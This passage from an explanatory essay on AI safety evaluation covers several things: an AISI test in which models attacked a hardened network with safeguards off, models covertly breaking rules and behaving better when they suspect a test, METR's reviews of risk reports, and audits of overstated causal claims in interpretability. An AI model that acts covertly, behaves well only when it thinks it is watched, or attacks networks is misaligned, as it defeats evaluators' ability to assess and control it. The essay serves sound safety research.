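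The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is above about 78%. The attempts do not establish its success rate on other networks, because all 12 had the same target.

The test conditions also limit what the result shows. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended. The test therefore shows that the model could complete the attack from that starting point when nobody was watching, but not that it could have gained the extra access by itself or escaped notice. The extra access matters less if a human attacker could provide it, for example with a stolen password. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation because a security team might need to notice only one of the many steps in an attack.

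Even so, the result is strong evidence of the capability described in OpenAI's second route to the Critical level, which is carrying out a new attack on a hardened target when given a broad goal. That definition does not mention active defenders. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and AISI judged that the test supported this rating for both models.

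Sol's failure is harder to interpret because Zero Energy resembles the larger shop in the earlier example. A model can fail to run that shop and still run a small one well. Sol did not break into this network with the tools and time it had, but it might still be able to break into a less secure one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, Sol succeeded at 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard.

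Those figures also weaken any argument from a margin of safety, because Sol did no worse as the labelled difficulty rose across the three levels. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39% on the same levels. The labels were therefore a poor guide to how difficult the challenges were for either model, though neither solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite".

Testers can also miss a capability by making too few attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's earlier and easier range, a 32-step attack, and AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At a success rate of 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would see all three fail 34% of the time. Partial progress was a useful warning in that test, because the model completed an average of 22 steps across all runs.

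A rule-out result can also go out of date quickly. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to resist AI models "for a lot longer". Once a developer can no longer rule a capability out, it has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. Other safeguards, such as account monitoring, have to catch the remaining 8.5%. AISI's test provides no evidence on whether they would, because it ran without the cyber safeguards.

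### Suspicion of being tested

One success can show that a model has a capability. A test of disposition has to show what the model would do when it believes a situation is real, but the model may be able to tell that it is being tested. If it behaves well in a test it has recognised, the developer needs to know whether recognising the test was necessary for the good behaviour.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions such as withholding information or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model's written reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have depended on the model recognising the tests.

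A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools on Claude Mythos Preview and found such unstated suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests. Searching only the written reasoning would have missed these cases.

Researchers can instead suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Misaligned behaviour increased in some tests, though generally not beyond the level of the company's earlier models.

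Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of test scenarios, in 8% when researchers suppress its representation of being tested, and in 2% when they suppress random directions to the same extent. The random control suggests that about one of the seven extra points comes from general disruption and the other six from suppressing the chosen representation. Suspicion of being tested was therefore necessary for only about 6% of the model's good behaviour, because the model still behaved well in 92% of scenarios without it. But a developer who reported the original 1% could be understating the rate of misbehaviour in real use about sevenfold.

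Even with a random control, the chosen direction may represent more than whether the scenario is a test. A scenario can look artificial because it contains an implausibly easy chance to steal something. A direction computed from such scenarios may partly represent temptation or danger, and suppressing it could make a model less cautious even if the model never suspected a test. A good comparison would separately suppress directions for danger or wrongdoing, as researchers did when they separated harmfulness from refusal.

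If suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested has no effect, its good behaviour may not have depended on the suspicion, or the suppression may have failed. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) built a model on which the method can be checked. They trained it to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, more often in tests than in normal use. The model also learned that a particular cue always meant a test. Steering it with a direction taken from the model before this training made it behave as in normal use even when the cue was present. So suppression can work on a model whose suspicion is known to affect its behaviour. However, type hints are harmless, and nobody has an equally certain example of a model that developed a dangerous disposition on its own and concealed it during tests.

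A model that never suspects a test can still give a misleading result, because training may have taught it to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to know whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Removing suspicion eliminates one reason a test might not represent real use, but the test scenarios also have to differ from those used in training.

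In its review of Opus 4.6, METR raised the more basic problem that Anthropic had not specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before the company would conclude that it had dangerous goals. Without such criteria, it is unclear which test results would count against the claim that a model has no dangerous goals. METR also expected models to recognise that Anthropic's simulated temptations were artificial, and it was uncertain about the company's claim that Opus 4.6 very probably could not hide bad goals from the assessment.

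### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines arguments that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The report acknowledges that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

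If one of these arguments fails, the others can partly make up for it. A model that cannot do serious damage in secret poses little risk whatever its disposition, and a model's capabilities matter less if its disposition is reliably good. A reader can therefore reject most of the arguments and still accept that the risk is low.

METR did roughly that in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

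The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. More importantly, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR would probably have reached the same verdict about a more dangerous model, its agreement adds little evidence that this one is safe.

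An assessment that depends on limited capabilities also has to be repeated as models improve. In 2025, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, partly because Claude Opus 4's capabilities were limited. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low rather than very low. It attributes this to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

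The evidence on capability has also had gaps. In its March review, METR found very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself, apart from another small survey of Anthropic's staff. METR said it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot have that kind of evidence.

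## How often claims go beyond their evidence

No known study counts how often AI safety papers claim that something is necessary when their evidence shows only that it is sufficient, or the reverse. The closest available are two audits of interpretability research from 2026. They compare the causal claims in papers with the methods used to support them, but don't cover unlearning, data filtering, red teaming or safety cases.

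### Fifty papers on a three-level scale

Joshi and colleagues scored 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models. They placed each claim on the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder twice, once for what the method can establish and once for the claim as worded.

| Rung | Typical method | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Predicting a property from activations | "correlates with", "predicts" |
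| 2. Intervention | Ablation, patching, steering | "causally affects", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Showing that no alternative gives the same behaviour | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method. Calling a component "necessary" after an ablation counts as a one-rung gap, because ablation is on rung 2 and necessity is on rung 3, but calling it "sufficient" after patching counts as no gap. On this scale, the claim that one direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal" would have a gap only for "necessary", although both words, in their strict sense, overstate the evidence. The audit therefore misses overstated claims of sufficiency, which matter most in a safeguard argument.

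Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 had a gap, or 53.5% (95% interval about 44% to 63%). Most of the gaps were one rung, but 23 claims used rung 3 language for a method that shows only association. Twelve of the 99 gaps came entirely from conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may mean only the circuit that the team found. If those 12 are not counted as gaps, the rate is 47.0%. With all 99 counted, the rate was about 53% both in abstracts and in the rest of the papers, so a shortage of space does not explain the strong wording.

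The average rate was 0.64 in the 16 papers on finding circuits and 0.35 in the seven applied papers, though seven papers are too few for a firm comparison. Circuit papers often describe a patching result by saying that part of the model "performs" a task, while applied papers tend to report whether a tool worked.

The overall rate of 53.5% is also less certain than its 95% interval indicates, because language models scored the claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main scores with some human oversight. Seven models, including Opus again, then scored the same claims from a fixed prompt, and the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus found 41.9% the second time. The interval reflects the choice of papers but not the choice of scorer, so "between a third and two thirds" is a fairer summary than 53.5%.

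The models agreed moderately well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording, against a threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Wording is hard to score even with a codebook. In the codebook, "encodes" is on rung 3, but in the same paper's checklist for authors, "X encodes Y" is on rung 1. A paper that reports grammar in a model's activations and uses the word "encodes" would have a two-rung gap in the audit but pass the checklist.

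The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". A paper still counted as having a gap if its abstract used the phrase "the circuit", even if its discussion included the caveat that other circuits might exist. Joshi and colleagues say that the rate measures what a reader could infer from the wording and is not evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One of their examples of overstated language comes from a paper whose results several groups have replicated.

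They did not test whether readers take the stronger meaning. Some evidence on this comes from social science. Silicon Canals reports that a University of Pennsylvania team found causal language in the titles or abstracts of 46% of 194,631 articles that relied on data from a single point in time. In the team's experiment with 1,105 people, described in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), readers often took such wording as causal evidence. Those articles were not based on experiments, though, whereas most gaps between claims and evidence in interpretability come from overstating what an experiment showed.

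### Missing assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for identification assumptions rather than strong verbs. These are conditions that must hold before a measured effect supports a causal claim. Patching, for example, requires that the patch does not open a route the model normally leaves unused. The patch in the toy network with an idle unit violated this assumption but still produced the expected output. A large patching effect is therefore a validation measure. It indicates that the intervention worked, but cannot by itself show that the assumption holds.

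One coder assessed ten papers using evidence from their main texts. Five treated a validation measure as causal support without separately stating the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two kept the measure and the assumptions separate, and both were critiques of existing methods. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them to some extent.

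Some of this coding is open to dispute, and there was no second coder to challenge it. Lin and Liu answer "no" on whether Wang and colleagues' paper on the Mary and John circuit includes tests that could count against its causal claim. But Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of attention heads that would make their circuit look most incomplete, and reported that the circuit failed. This search seems to directly test the assumption that the circuit includes every route.

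Two people then coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. This adds almost nothing to the first result, because an abstract would not normally show whether the paper has such a section. They also judged that 19 of the 30 papers used a validation measure in place of assumptions, or 26 if disagreements between the two coders are counted against the paper rather than in its favour.

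Agreement between the two coders, again on a scale where 0 means chance agreement, was 0.43 on that question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the lower figure strengthens their case, since clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. That may be true of the abstracts, but the papers could state their assumptions clearly on pages that the coders did not read.

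Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers to cover four kinds of method and include influential work. The sample shows that the problem occurs in prominent papers but, as they acknowledge, cannot show how common it is.

Only a pilot study covers alignment research more broadly. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) was the sole coder of ten papers, as a first step towards a larger study with two coders. Nine papers discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. The four papers on red teaming and robustness reported worst-case results, but the six on interpretability and training from human feedback did not, which matters if anyone uses those six to support a claim about every case.

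Close reading can find problems that counting words would miss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the safety case attached evidence directly to its claims, with no argument for why the evidence supported them. The text also relied on a restriction to severe harm from scheming, but the top-level claim omitted it and so appeared to cover every kind of harm from misalignment.

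Counting mismatches between necessity and sufficiency directly would require this kind of reading on a larger scale. For each paper in a random sample, two people would record which condition the safety argument requires and which one the experiment tested. Neither audit recorded which condition the safety argument required, so neither can show whether an overstated claim would have affected a decision about safety.

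### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers doubt that causal claims about a model's internals are the right thing to worry about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now judges a method by whether it works on a proxy task, a measurable task chosen to track progress towards a real goal.

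In their main example, Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. The researchers used a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts and only partly understood what was happening inside the model. On the pragmatic view, this was a success whether or not the direction was *the* mechanism by which the model recognises tests.

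*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes a similar point, that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of it is wrong. An argument often requires only that the feature be useful in this way. For example, a critic can use the refusal direction to break a model's safeguards without having a correct theory of refusal.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a task is informative only if it carries over to new conditions. Two explanations of a model may predict the same result on the proxy task but different results after release. They cite methods that worked at first and then failed, such as edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. In their view, researchers who state what their evidence can and cannot distinguish will know in advance which changes might break a method.

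The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and they tell researchers to test on different data. Both sides also cite the disappointing performance of classifiers built on sparse autoencoders when the data changed. Nanda and colleagues think this shows the value of proxy tasks, which exposed the problem, while Joshi and colleagues take it as support for causal theory, which could have been used to predict it.

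Even for the same feature, success in one use may not carry over to another. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a toy model whose true features were known. Some units never became active when their matching feature was present, so ablating them had no effect, yet steering with them changed that feature strongly. Someone who tested only steering would judge such a unit a success, but it would be useless for monitoring.

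The Sonnet example also depends on a causal claim. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty in such work is checking that the behaviour changed because the model no longer recognised the test, rather than because of a side effect. A pragmatic researcher doesn't need to explain the whole model, but does need to explain the part that the safety argument uses.

Testing under new conditions is better than relying on causal theory when someone can create those conditions. The case for causal theory is strongest when nobody can, as with future models or attacks. Even then, the theory rests on its own assumptions, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that proving a feature is uniquely recoverable does not show that the model uses it.

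### Four remedies applied to one claim

The invented model refused 90 of 100 harmful prompts before an ablation and 45 after it. Its developers would be wrong to write that the removed component is "necessary for refusal", because the model still refused some prompts without it. Researchers have proposed four ways to catch this mistake.

| Remedy | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Match verbs to methods | It becomes "ablating the component reduces refusals" |
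| State the assumptions | The developers must write that no other route leads to refusal |
| Report separate scores | Necessity is 0.5, alongside a score for random components |
| Audit the work in public | Other teams repeat the test on new prompts and post the results |

Joshi and colleagues' checklist is meant to match verbs to methods. Authors write down the rung of their method and the rung of their claim, and if the claim is higher, they either run stronger experiments or choose a weaker verb. The checklist takes little effort to use, and rewording is often the right response. But if a developer's repair argument needs the component to be necessary, rewording the claim only makes the gap in the argument visible, and the developer still lacks evidence of necessity.

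Lin and Liu would require more. Authors would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They would then list their assumptions in a numbered section, with what would count against each one and how the conclusions would change if it failed. In the example this would probably expose the error, because anyone who wrote the assumption down would see that the 45 remaining refusals contradict it. Lin and Liu recognise the risk that authors will paste in standard paragraphs.

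Barez and colleagues ask for two numbers in place of one verdict. If $M$ is the model's performance on the behaviour,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{component removed}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only component active}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}.$$

One remedy is to report both necessity and sufficiency, and to compare each score with the score for random components of the same size. In the Mary and John circuit, the three name movers have a necessity of 0.05, and the full set of 26 heads has a sufficiency of 0.87. This remedy best fits the distinction between the two conditions, because a high score on one cannot replace a score on the other. However, both scores are still averages and depend on the method of removal.

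Public audits would add to what authors report about their own work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods made them hard to compare. Lan and colleagues want a permanent public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticism of published work, and gradually turn what they learn into shared guidelines.

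They also built a simple tool in which a language model checks an explanation of a circuit against ten guidelines, with separate entries for evidence of sufficiency and necessity. In a demonstration on a toy explanation of the Mary and John circuit, it marked eight as met. The explanation failed the other two because it did not cover repeated runs from different starting points, or what happens when a search could discard either of two equally good parts. The second check is useful wherever a circuit has redundant parts. But the tool uses only the written explanation, so a paper could pass even if the experiment it describes was badly done. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and none of the four proposals includes a test of whether papers that follow it make fewer claims beyond their evidence.
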